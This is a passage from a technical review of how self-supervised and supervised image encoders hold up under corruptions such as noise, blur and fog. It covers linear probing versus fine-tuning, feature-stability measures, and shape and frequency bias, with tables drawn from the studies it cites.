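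Shi and colleagues controlled for more of these differences by training every network themselves with the same augmentations. Differences in augmentation therefore can't explain why the label-free encoders in their digit-and-photograph test kept information about the photograph and the supervised encoder lost it.

They also divided the loss of accuracy under a shift into two parts. Let $a$ be accuracy on the original pictures, $a'$ accuracy on the shifted pictures with the same linear classifier, and $a^*$ accuracy on the shifted pictures after retraining the classifier on a small number of them. Then

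$$a - a' = (a - a^*) + (a^* - a')$$

The first part is what the encoder loses, because even a classifier suited to the new pictures can't recover it. The second is what the original classifier loses by relying on the wrong features. (Shi and colleagues call the total effective robustness, but it is the plain drop in accuracy, without the fitted line of Taori and colleagues.)

| Pretraining | Total loss (points) | Lost by the encoder | Lost by the classifier |
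|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 48.4 | 47.6 | 0.8 |
| Joint-embedding | 48.5 | 13.7 | 34.8 |
| Autoencoders | 49.3 | 20.0 | 29.3 |

These figures are for recognizing the photograph. The total losses are almost identical, but nearly all of the supervised loss comes from the encoder, while most of the label-free methods' loss comes from the classifier.

The linear probes in the DINOv2 and DINOv3 tables were trained only on clean images. Their ImageNet-C scores therefore combine information missing from the encoder's features with the probe's failure to use information that is still there. Two encoders with the same mCE could differ widely in how much they still represent about a noisy image. Retraining the probes on a few corrupted images would separate the two effects, but the result would no longer be a standard ImageNet-C score.

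## How frozen features, fine-tuning and feature similarity change the ranking

MAE's ViT-H does much worse on ImageNet-C when its features are frozen than when it is fine-tuned. Its error was 61.4 with a linear probe (Oquab et al.) and 33.8 after fine-tuning (He et al.). That difference is twice the gap between DINOv2 and OpenCLIP at equal clean accuracy.

### Features that a linear probe cannot use

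A linear probe can only weight features and add them up. Suppose an encoder has two features, each either +1 or −1, and a picture shows a dog when they are equal and a cat when they differ. The two features determine the answer, but no linear classifier can get more than three of the four combinations right. One more trained layer could multiply the features and classify all four correctly. MAE's features seem to be partly like this, since fine-tuning one block made the large encoder much more accurate.

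Contrastive and masked models differ here because of what follows the encoder during pretraining. A contrastive loss compares pictures by cosine similarity after only a small projection head, so the encoder's features for similar pictures must already be fairly close together. MAE's encoder is followed by a decoder with several transformer layers. The decoder can interpret complicated features, so the loss does little to keep the encoder's features simple. Fine-tuning removes most of this disadvantage for masked models, which is why they often overtake contrastive ones on clean images.

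As an invented example, suppose that ordinary reference models' accuracy on corrupted images equals 1.5 times their accuracy on clean images, minus 64 percentage points.

| Evaluation | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Contrastive | 76 | 50 | 26 |
| Linear probe | Masked | 68 | 38 | 30 |
| Fine-tuning | Contrastive | 82 | 59 | 23 |
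| Fine-tuning | Masked | 86 | 65 | 21 |

The contrastive model leads by 12 points on corrupted images under the linear probe, but the masked model leads by 6 after fine-tuning. The ranking by accuracy drop also reverses. All four results lie exactly on the reference line, so their effective robustness is zero. The rankings changed only because fine-tuning raised the masked model's clean accuracy by 18 points and the contrastive model's by 6.

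If the fine-tuned masked model had scored 58% on corrupted images instead of 65%, it would be 7 points below the line and behind the contrastive model, despite its higher clean accuracy. MAE's results at ViT-B look more like this second case.

### Distortion of features during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on clean images, but it can lower accuracy under distribution shift. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten distribution-shift tests. On average, fine-tuned models were 2 percentage points more accurate than linear-probed models on images like their training data, but 7 points less accurate on shifted images.

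Their explanation starts with the new classification layer, or head, which usually begins at random values. Its early errors are large, and the resulting updates change the encoder while the head is still learning. Kumar and colleagues analyzed this in a two-layer linear network $f(x) = v^\top B x$, where $B$ is the encoder and $v$ the head. With a squared loss, the gradient for the encoder is

$$\nabla_B L = 2 \sum_i (v^\top B x_i - y_i)\, v x_i^\top$$

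Every term contains a training input $x_i$, so the updates change the encoder's response only to patterns that occur in the training data. Meanwhile, the head adapts to the changed features.

In an invented example, a network has a single feature, $b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$, and pretraining has set both $b_1$ and $b_2$ to 1. The correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, but the training data vary only in $x_1$. A linear probe learns a weight of $v = 1$ on the feature, which is also right for $x_2$. Fine-tuning in small steps from $v = 0$ ends at about $v = 0.79$ and $b_1 = 1.27$. Their product is 1, so the network fits the training data perfectly. But $b_2$ is still 1, so the output rises by only 0.79 when $x_2$ rises by 1.

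Kumar and colleagues recommend training a linear probe and then fine-tuning from that head. In the example, the probe's error is already zero, so fine-tuning would change nothing. On their ten tests, the two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data.

The shifts included sketches, renditions and satellite pictures from other regions, but not ImageNet-C. The argument could still apply to noise, because clean photographs contain little fine grain and fine-tuning on them would hardly change how the encoder responds to it. The harm from fine-tuning also depends on the pretrained features being good, which fits DINOv2 better than MAE, whose corruption error was far lower after fine-tuning than with a frozen encoder. Strong augmentation may reduce the harm, since it adds more kinds of pattern to the training data.

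### Adversarial attacks on frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Fine-tuning also reduced the advantage of label-free encoders under deliberate attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven joint-embedding ResNet-50 encoders with a supervised one. Some attacks computed a separate small change for each image, and others applied the same change to every image in the dataset. The table gives the accuracy of frozen encoders on ImageNet and, under "transfer", their average accuracy over several smaller classification datasets. VICReg, like Barlow Twins, matches views while keeping features from duplicating one another.

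| Encoder | ImageNet, clean (%) | ImageNet, attacked (%) | Transfer, clean (%) | Transfer, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.1 | 34.5 | 74.6 | 31.2 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 | 80.7 | 35.6 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 | 79.2 | 32.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 40.5 | 80.5 | 40.3 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 | 78.7 | 36.6 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 | 79.9 | 37.7 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 | 80.3 | 37.8 |
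| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 | 73.1 | 33.0 |

In Çağatan and colleagues' ImageNet table, MoCo v3 and BYOL clearly score higher than the supervised encoder under attack. DINO and SwAV, which come closest to it in clean accuracy, do not, although the paper describes the label-free encoders as consistently more robust. On the smaller datasets, all seven label-free encoders score higher than the supervised one under attack, but six of them also have higher clean accuracy.

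When the team fine-tuned the encoders instead of freezing them, the gap between label-free and supervised models narrowed considerably. This is consistent with fine-tuning overwriting part of what pretraining contributed. The study offers only a parallel to common corruptions, because it measured attacks and not noise, blur or weather. Under gamma distortion and shuffling, most of Zhong and colleagues' label-free encoders kept their advantage after fine-tuning.

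Attacks removed 71% of the first MoCo's accuracy and 52% of MoCo v2's. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to MoCo v2's nonlinear projection head and only a marginal part to its stronger augmentation. The pretraining loss compares the head's outputs, but the linear probe uses features from below the head, so even an ordinary linear probe involves a choice of layer.

### Linear probes at every layer

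In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested that choice in 15 vision transformers of several sizes, including DINOv2, DINOv3, AIMv2 and ViTs trained on ImageNet-21K labels. Each transformer block applies self-attention and then a small feedforward network, which expands the features, applies a nonlinear activation function and shrinks them again. The team trained linear probes at eight points in each block and compared them with the usual probe on the last block's output.

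Across 18 datasets, the best point to take features from was just after the activation function in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. The best depth varied, but it was usually in the second half of the network and most often the last block. In the supervised ViT-B, the last block's activations were worse than those of earlier blocks on many datasets.

Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on five corruption types from CIFAR-10-C (contrast, Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and speckle noise). Averaged over all 15 models, the best point in the network to probe beat the usual one by more as severity rose, and it lay earlier in the network. The team chose the best point by its score on the test images, so the gains are an upper limit on what someone could achieve without the test labels.

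Across all datasets, taking features from the best point in the network instead of the last layer reduced the error by 15.7% for the supervised ViTs, 12.1% for DINOv2, 10.8% for AIMv2 and 7.6% for DINOv3. The models that processed more image data in pretraining gained less. DINOv3's last layer already performs close to its best point, so a comparison that uses only last layers favors it over the supervised ViTs.

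In a second experiment, the probes were both trained and scored on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Results are available for three corruptions at the highest severity, and the table shows those for the base-size models.

| Encoder and layer | Contrast (%) | Motion blur (%) | Speckle noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT, last layer | 82.2 | 68.9 | 60.1 |
| Supervised ViT, best point | 84.2 | 76.2 | 70.6 |
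| DINOv2, last layer | 90.2 | 80.5 | 76.8 |
| DINOv2, best point | 91.3 | 83.5 | 80.8 |
| DINOv3, last layer | 90.8 | 81.5 | 76.4 |
| DINOv3, best point | 91.0 | 81.5 | 79.0 |

On speckle noise, DINOv3 leads the supervised ViT by 16.3 points at the last layer but by only 8.4 at the best point in the network. About half of the gap therefore comes from information that the supervised network still has elsewhere but that is harder to use at its last layer. On motion blur, DINOv3 leads DINOv2, the other label-free model, by one point at the last layer but trails it by two at the best point. With 2,000 test images, differences this small could be chance.

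Both label-free encoders are well ahead of the supervised one on every corruption in the table, but they were also trained on far more image data and with larger teachers, so their lead can't be attributed to the absence of labels alone.

Odonnat and colleagues also probed the supervised ViT-B before and after fine-tuning it on each of four datasets, two of them corrupted. Before fine-tuning, middle layers did best on the corrupted images. Afterward, accuracy rose steadily toward the last layer, so the useful information was available where the classifier reads it. They fine-tuned the network on images with the same corruption as the test images, so this result doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues, whose concern is shifts that fine-tuning did not cover.

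The study did not include MAE, SimMIM, SimCLR or MoCo. Park and colleagues found that SimMIM's probe accuracy on clean images falls in its last layers, while MoCo v3's keeps rising. A last-layer probe may therefore understate a masked encoder's robustness more than a contrastive encoder's.

### DivergenceRadius

Another approach skips the classifier and measures how far the features move when a picture changes. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, defined a measure of this kind, DivergenceRadius. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and find the smallest ball that contains the vectors of all altered versions of a picture. The measure is the ball's radius:

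$$R(x) = \min_{c} \max_{k} \lVert f(P(x,k)) - c \rVert$$

where $P(x,k)$ is picture $x$ altered with strength $k$ (the unaltered picture counts as one version) and $c$ is the center of the ball. A radius of 0 means that the features never move, and 1 means that they spread evenly around the origin. For just two versions with a cosine similarity of 0.98, the radius is 0.1.

A simpler measure would use the lowest cosine similarity between any two versions. Liu and colleagues prefer the ball because of cases such as three vectors at 120 degrees to one another. These vectors are spread as evenly as possible and the ball's radius is 1, but the cosine measure reaches only 0.75 of its maximum. In their experiments, where features moved much less, the two measures led to the same conclusions.

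Four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2 were tested on images from three datasets. The images were altered with nine corruptions (JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, elastic distortion, fog, frost, Gaussian noise and glass blur), each at five strengths.

| Models compared | More stable features | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B and CLIP ResNet-50 | ViT-B | None |
| CLIP ViT-L and CLIP ResNet-50×64 | ViT-L | None |
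| CLIP ViT-B and CLIP ViT-L | ViT-B | None |
| CLIP ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50×64 | ResNet-50 | A few on food photographs |
| DINOv2 ViT-g and DINOv2 ViT-L | ViT-g | None |
| DINOv2 ViT-L and CLIP ViT-L | DINOv2, on six alterations | CLIP, on defocus blur, elastic distortion and frost |

Transformers were more stable than ResNets, and size had opposite effects in the two families. At the same size, neither DINOv2 nor CLIP was more stable overall. On ImageNet, DINOv2's average radius was less than half of CLIP's under JPEG compression (0.038 versus 0.084) but larger under defocus blur (0.146 versus 0.108). The defocus result is surprising if robustness comes from augmentation, because DINOv2 is trained on blurred views. None of the six models learned from class labels, so the ranking can't show whether label-free features are more stable than supervised ones.

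*Align & Invert* (Sfountouris, Daras and Giampouras, 2025) compares the features of individual patches instead of whole pictures. Its method restores a degraded picture with an image generator guided by DINOv2's features. Because the sharp original is unavailable, the method first uses features from the degraded picture, then switches to features from its own partial reconstruction. The paper measures the mismatch as the average squared distance between corresponding patch features. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a squared distance of 0.2.

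They report that DINOv2's patch features stay stable under blur and reduced resolution, and that DINOv2 worked better than CLIP as a guide. But stable features don't guarantee correct answers, as with MAE under blur, and the guide here also improves as the reconstruction does. These results are weaker evidence about corruption error than a classification test would be.

### Stable features and accurate answers

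Liu and colleagues tested whether shifts in a model's features predict its loss of accuracy. They used CLIP ViT-L without labeled training, matching each image to the text of the class names, and DINOv2 ViT-g with a linear probe. The table shows the accuracy lost, in points, for each alteration.

| Alteration | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
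| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

Within each model, alterations that moved the features further generally reduced accuracy more, with a correlation of 0.89 to 0.94 between average radius and lost accuracy over the nine alterations. However, CLIP's features moved furthest under defocus blur on ImageNet, while its accuracy fell most under glass blur. The alterations were mild compared with those in ImageNet-C. DINOv2 lost an average of 1.9 points on ImageNet, while its mCE of 28.2 implies a loss of roughly nine points on ImageNet-C.

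These correlations don't show that the model with more stable features is more accurate on corrupted images. Testing that would require accuracies for many models with the same kind of classifier, but Liu and colleagues report them for only two models, which used different kinds. The two models' clean accuracy on ImageNet also differed widely, at 68.4% for CLIP and 86.6% for DINOv2. On Food101, a set of food photographs, their clean accuracy was closer, at 92.0% and 94.1%, and DINOv2's advantage was smaller. DINOv2 lost 4.8 points on average, compared with 6.1 for CLIP, and CLIP did better under contrast changes.

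The clearest evidence against ranking models by stability alone comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues trained CLIP to be more stable. Starting from the original encoder $f$, they trained a new one, $f'$, to minimize

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(f'(x), f'(P(x,k))\right)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(f(x), f'(x)\right)\right]$$

The first term rewards similar features for a picture and its JPEG-compressed version. The second keeps the new features close to the old ones.

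| $\lambda$ | Average DivergenceRadius | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.61 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 67.99 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.31 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the encoder had the best stability score in the table but was the worst classifier. Its features hardly moved under compression, yet it classified only 0.16% of clean images correctly, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The features may have collapsed toward a single point, or they may only have stopped matching CLIP's text features. With $\lambda = 1$, the features became more stable than the original CLIP's, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

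## Whether shape bias or frequency reliance predicts corruption error

Stable features don't guarantee accurate predictions, so researchers have also looked at the cues an encoder uses. According to Park and colleagues, contrastive encoders rely on shape and low spatial frequencies. If networks that rely on these cues tolerate corruption, contrastive encoders should make fewer errors on ImageNet-C.

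A higher shape bias doesn't reliably lower corruption error. Relying on low frequencies helps under blur, helps less under noise, and hurts under fog and low contrast. It is also doubtful that contrastive pretraining increases this reliance, because among ResNet-50 networks, contrastive encoders were worse than an ordinary supervised network at recognizing images from low frequencies alone.

### Predictions for noise, blur, fog and contrast

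To find out which frequencies a corruption alters, one can subtract the original picture $x$ from the corrupted picture $C(x)$ and look at the difference. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* summarizes the result as the share of the difference's energy that lies at high frequencies:

$$h = \frac{\lVert H(C(x) - x) \rVert^2}{\lVert C(x) - x \rVert^2}$$

where $H$ is a high-pass filter.

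Gaussian noise adds an independent random value to every pixel, so its energy is spread evenly over all frequencies. It counts as a high-frequency corruption only by comparison with photographs, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies. Lowering contrast moves every pixel toward the mean brightness $m$. If $C(x) = m + a(x - m)$ with $a$ below 1, the change to the image is $(a-1)(x-m)$, a faint negative of the photograph, so its energy is also mostly at low frequencies. Fog mainly changes low frequencies too, while blur removes high ones.

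A network that relies on low frequencies should do well under blur, which removes high frequencies, and under noise, which lies mostly in high frequencies. It should do badly under fog and low contrast. Even if contrastive encoders rely on low frequencies, they should do better on some corruptions and worse on others. Seven of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C are noise or blur, while only four (fog, frost, brightness and contrast) mainly alter low frequencies, so the average over all types favors such a network.

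### Networks with a built-in frequency filter

The most direct test in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* filters the input images of a ResNet-50 during both training and testing. One network receives only low frequencies, and another receives all but the very lowest. A third has no filter but is trained on images with Gaussian noise. The table gives average accuracy for groups of corruptions, where noise covers the Gaussian, shot and impulse types, and blur covers defocus, glass and zoom.

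| ResNet-50 | Clean (%) | Noise (%) | Blur (%) | Fog and contrast (%) | All 12 types tested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 50.8 | 50.9 |
| Low frequencies only | 70.8 | 48.4 | 53.3 | 37.5 | 52.4 |
| Lowest frequencies removed | 75.0 | 38.5 | 35.7 | 56.9 | 47.9 |
| Trained with Gaussian noise | 74.3 | 68.5 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 57.4 |

All the results go in the predicted direction. The network with only low frequencies is 10.4 points more accurate than the ordinary one on blur, even though it is 5.4 points less accurate on clean images. On fog and contrast, it is 13.3 points less accurate. Its average over all 12 corruption types is only 1.5 points higher, which hides both the gain on blur and the loss on fog and contrast.

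The gain on noise is smaller than one might expect. The filter keeps a 45 × 45 square of the 224 × 224 Fourier transform. That square holds about 4% of the energy of noise spread evenly across frequencies, so the filter reduces the noise to a fifth of its original amplitude. Yet this network is 20 points less accurate on noise than the one trained with noise. Networks must therefore learn much more from noise training than to ignore high frequencies.

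The frequency account fails more clearly for fog. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a network trained with random noise that matched fog's average strength at every frequency was less accurate on fog than an ordinary network at every severity. Its accuracy was 90.9% against 96.1% at the mildest severity and 46.3% against 74.3% at the worst. Two disturbances can therefore alter the same frequencies by the same average amount and still pose different problems for a network. The study suggests that photographs hold so much of their information at low frequencies that a network cannot easily learn to ignore disturbances there.

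The known results for contrastive encoders only partly fit the predictions. As predicted, MoCo v3 tolerated high-frequency noise in Park and colleagues' test, and SimCLR did well under uniform noise. But SimCLR also did well on low-contrast images and on images with low frequencies removed, where a network that relied on low frequencies should have done badly.

### Stylized pictures and edge maps

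The idea that shape bias protects against corruption comes from the 2018 study that introduced the measure of shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting randomly chosen from almost 80,000. This leaves outlines mostly intact but makes texture useless for telling classes apart. To check that texture was no longer useful, they trained a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary pictures but only 10.0% of stylized ones.

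A ResNet-50 trained on the stylized pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the ordinary network. It was also more accurate on almost every distortion tested, although it had trained on none of them. The exception was low-pass filtering, a form of blur, on which it did worse. If shape bias and reliance on low frequencies were the same thing, it should have done well on blur. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the paintings added too much high-frequency detail to the training pictures.

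Stylization both removes texture cues and makes the training pictures more varied, so either change could explain the gain. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two using edge maps, black-and-white drawings of a picture's contours, which remove texture without adding new styles. They pretrained ResNet-18 networks on edge maps, stylized pictures or combinations of these, then fine-tuned them on data that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean pictures from 20 ImageNet classes. The table gives their answers on 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the shape bias calculated from those answers, and their average accuracy on the 15 corruptions.

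| Pretraining pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

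Training on edge maps more than tripled shape bias but lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures by 2.7 points. The most robust network, trained on blended pictures, had the lowest shape bias of the five networks trained on altered pictures. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that style variation improves robustness as a form of augmentation, and that shape bias is a byproduct. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked almost as well as styles taken from paintings, which fits this explanation.

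They also describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylized photographs. It did give more shape answers (46 against 34), but it also gave more texture answers, so it isn't more shape-biased by the usual ratio. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this comparison.

A further experiment suggests why shape bias is a poor predictor. Mummadi and colleagues froze the convolution weights of the ordinary network and retrained only the scale and shift values of its normalization layers on corrupted pictures. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. The network already had features that survive blur but gave them little weight, so its shape bias, a measure of preference, could not reveal them. (This training used the test corruption, so the result is not a fair benchmark score.)

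### Correlations across 48 ResNet-50 networks

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for the same relationship in 48 networks with the same architecture. The networks were all trained on ImageNet without extra data, but with different augmentations, losses or training recipes. They tested every network on the same system with the same image processing. Besides shape bias, they measured low-frequency bias, which is a network's accuracy on low-pass filtered images divided by its accuracy on clean ones, averaged over four filters that keep the lowest 10% to 40% of frequencies.

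In a study of 48 networks, the only regular pattern for shape bias was that more shape-biased networks were less accurate on ordinary pictures. Low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with robustness across all 48 networks, but it had a moderate one when the study excluded networks trained against adversarial attacks. The study's robustness score averages results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, so it measures more than robustness to corruption.

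Networks with similar biases can differ in their accuracy on corrupted images. One network trained with AugMix and one trained against moderate attacks had nearly equal low-frequency biases, 0.74 and 0.73. Their accuracies on ImageNet-C were 50.8% and 40.8%, and the difference in their clean accuracies (77.5% and 73.2%) explains only part of that gap. Another network, which Geirhos and colleagues had trained on stylized and ordinary pictures and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, had about the same shape bias as the standard supervised network (20% and 21%). Yet it was 2.4 points more accurate on ImageNet-C, with a clean accuracy only 0.6 points higher. It therefore kept some of the robustness gained from stylized pictures after losing its preference for shape.

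The 48 networks include several joint-embedding encoders, each with a classifier trained on labels. The table compares four of them with the standard supervised network.

| ResNet-50 | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Shape bias (%) | Low-frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.2 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 21 | 0.63 |
| SimCLRv2 | 74.9 | 44.3 | 40.7 | 23 | 0.55 |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 33 | 0.56 |
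| SwAV | 75.3 | 41.5 | 37.6 | 18 | 0.43 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 39.6 | 35.9 | 18 | 0.44 |

All four self-supervised encoders have a lower low-frequency bias than the supervised network, and only MoCo v3 has a clearly higher shape bias, so the first step of the inference fails for these encoders. Park and colleagues tested transformers and added high-frequency noise, whereas Gavrikov and Keuper removed high frequencies. Both results can be right, because an encoder may tolerate high-frequency noise and still need fine detail to recognize an object.

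SimCLRv2 and MoCo v3 are more accurate on ImageNet-C than the supervised network, by 3.2 and 2.4 points, with slightly lower clean accuracy. Neither shape bias nor low-frequency bias predicts this, since both encoders have a lower low-frequency bias than the supervised network and SimCLRv2 has almost the same shape bias. Augmentation is a more likely explanation. Consistent with this, their lead shrinks to about one point each on ImageNet-C-bar, and SwAV and DINO also do worse relative to the supervised network on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C.

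The supervised network seemed about 13 points more robust than DINO in the earlier comparison, which was based on Chhipa and colleagues' results, but the gap is only 1.5 points when both networks are tested the same way. Gavrikov and Keuper note that some researchers resize and crop the ImageNet-C files a second time, which discards detail. This may be why Chhipa and colleagues found a much higher error for DINO (71.5%, against 60.4% here).

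### Two networks specialized by frequency

If no single frequency preference suits every corruption, two networks with opposite preferences might do better together. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* presents RoHL, which combines such a pair. RoHL fine-tunes one network on Gaussian noise and blur to help it withstand high-frequency corruptions, and the other on contrast changes to help it withstand low-frequency ones, then averages their predictions.

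The first specialist also has a penalty on rapid variation in the feature maps $F_c$ of its first layer:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{label}} + \lambda \sum_{c} \sum_{i,j} \left( |F_{c,i,j+1} - F_{c,i,j}| + |F_{c,i+1,j} - F_{c,i,j}| \right)$$

A layer that responds to noise has very different values at neighboring positions, which incurs a large penalty, so training favors smoother responses. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. All networks used AugMix, and the corrupted error is a plain average.

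| Network or pair | Clean error (%) | Corrupted error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix network | 11.8 | 40.9 |
| Noise and blur specialist | 16.0 | 31.5 |
| Contrast specialist | 11.8 | 39.1 |
| Two AugMix networks | 10.9 | 39.1 |
| Two networks, each trained on noise, blur and contrast | 11.0 | 29.0 |
| Two specialists | 11.7 | 25.9 |

The specialists improve on the pair of AugMix networks by 13.2 points, but training both members on all the added alterations is enough to gain 10.1 of those points. Specialization and the smoothness penalty together account for the other 3.1 points and raise clean error by 0.7 points.

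On full ImageNet with ResNet-50, RoHL reached a clean error of 22.7% and an mCE of 47.9, compared with 24.0% and 51.9 for a pair of networks both trained with AugMix and another broad augmentation method. Unlike RoHL, that pair was not fine-tuned on noise, blur or contrast, so the comparison mixes the effect of specialization with that of extra augmentation. RoHL's fine-tuning also overlaps with the test, which includes Gaussian noise and contrast. However, RoHL also had a lower average error than the matching pair on real traffic scenes in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms (14.5% against 16.2%).

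### Low frequencies first in FastDINOv2

Unlike RoHL, which trained its networks with labels, *FastDINOv2* changes the frequency content of the images used in label-free pretraining. For the first 75% of epochs, DINOv2 trains on crops at half their normal width and height, which removes the finest detail and cuts the number of patches by three quarters. For the last 25%, it trains on full-size crops with Gaussian noise added to a random square of each image. The table compares this schedule with ordinary DINOv2 for ViT-B on ImageNet, using a linear probe.

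| Pretraining | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | Training time (days) | Computation (GFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 77.8 | 56.5 | 16.6 | 494 |
| FastDINOv2 | 76.2 | 56.7 | 10.3 | 220 |

At this scale, the new schedule reaches about the same corruption error with much less computation, but its clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower.

Smaller runs, with ViT-S on 100 classes, separate the effect of the schedule from that of the noise. The next table groups their results by corruption type. The noise group covers four types, the blur group covers five, and the low-frequency group consists of brightness, contrast, fog and frost.

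| Pretraining | Clean (%) | Noise (%) | Blur (%) | Low-frequency group (%) | All 19 types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 78.6 | 32.8 | 42.8 | 53.4 | 46.8 |
| Low frequencies first, no noise | 78.4 | 30.9 | 42.5 | 55.1 | 46.6 |
| Low frequencies first, noise later | 78.4 | 57.3 | 43.9 | 55.9 | 52.9 |

An encoder that spends most of its training on coarse pictures appears to rely more on fine detail, judging by its errors. It did better on low-frequency corruptions and worse on noise, as did the filtered network that lacked the lowest frequencies. *FastDINOv2* concludes that the schedule biases the encoder toward high frequencies and attributes this to their arrival late in training. The frequencies in the training pictures therefore don't reliably predict which ones an encoder ends up using.

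Adding noise raised accuracy on the four noise types by over 24 points compared with DINOv2, and this gain accounts for about 85% of the total improvement. The other 15 types gained 1.1 points on average. The noise didn't cause the usual loss on fog and contrast. In a separate run without the low-frequency stage, adding squares of noise raised accuracy on the low-frequency group from 46.4% to 48.6%, perhaps because most of each picture stayed clean. Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so the gain on noise is weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

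### Frequency and contrastive regularizers

A loss can also encourage reliance on low frequencies directly. Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the added term

$$L_{\mathrm{aux}} = \mathrm{MSE}(a_x, a_{x'})$$

where $a_x$ is a layer's response to its input and $a_{x'}$ its response to a low-pass filtered version of that input. They applied it to the first three convolutional layers. A second network kept the ordinary layers and had the supervised contrastive loss of SupCon as its added term. Both networks used labels throughout.

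| ResNet-18 | Clean (%) | Noise (%) | Blur (%) | Fog (%) | Contrast (%) | All 19 types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 51.5 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 53.8 | 68.3 |
| Low-frequency term | 84.2 | 49.6 | 72.8 | 68.8 | 52.6 | 68.6 |
| Supervised contrastive term | 86.2 | 51.1 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 54.6 | 69.1 |

The low-frequency term had the predicted effect on blur, fog and contrast but not on noise. Almost all of the drop in accuracy on noise came from impulse noise, where accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Accuracy on the other three noise types hardly changed. Impulse noise turns random pixels black or white, and these large changes also affect low frequencies, which may be why the term didn't help.

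The contrastive term gave the best average accuracy on corrupted pictures, but it raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points and corrupted accuracy by only 0.8, so the gap between the two grew slightly. Ranabhat and colleagues had expected both terms to work by increasing shape bias, but they did not measure it, and they acknowledge that the contrastive network may have used backgrounds or other shortcuts instead.

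## What happens when the pretraining images are corrupted

Most of the encoders compared so far were pretrained on clean images and exposed to noise, blur or fog only during testing. Some fields have no clean images to train on. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ditch the Denoiser* that radar satellites record every scene with speckle noise and that sky noise can hide faint objects in telescope images. An encoder pretrained on such images can adapt to the noise, but it must learn to separate the noise from the scene without clean images for reference.

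Noise added as augmentation, as in *FastDINOv2*, changes each time an image appears in training. In a corrupted dataset, each image's noise pattern stays the same, so a method that learns by recognizing altered copies of an image can use the pattern as a cue.

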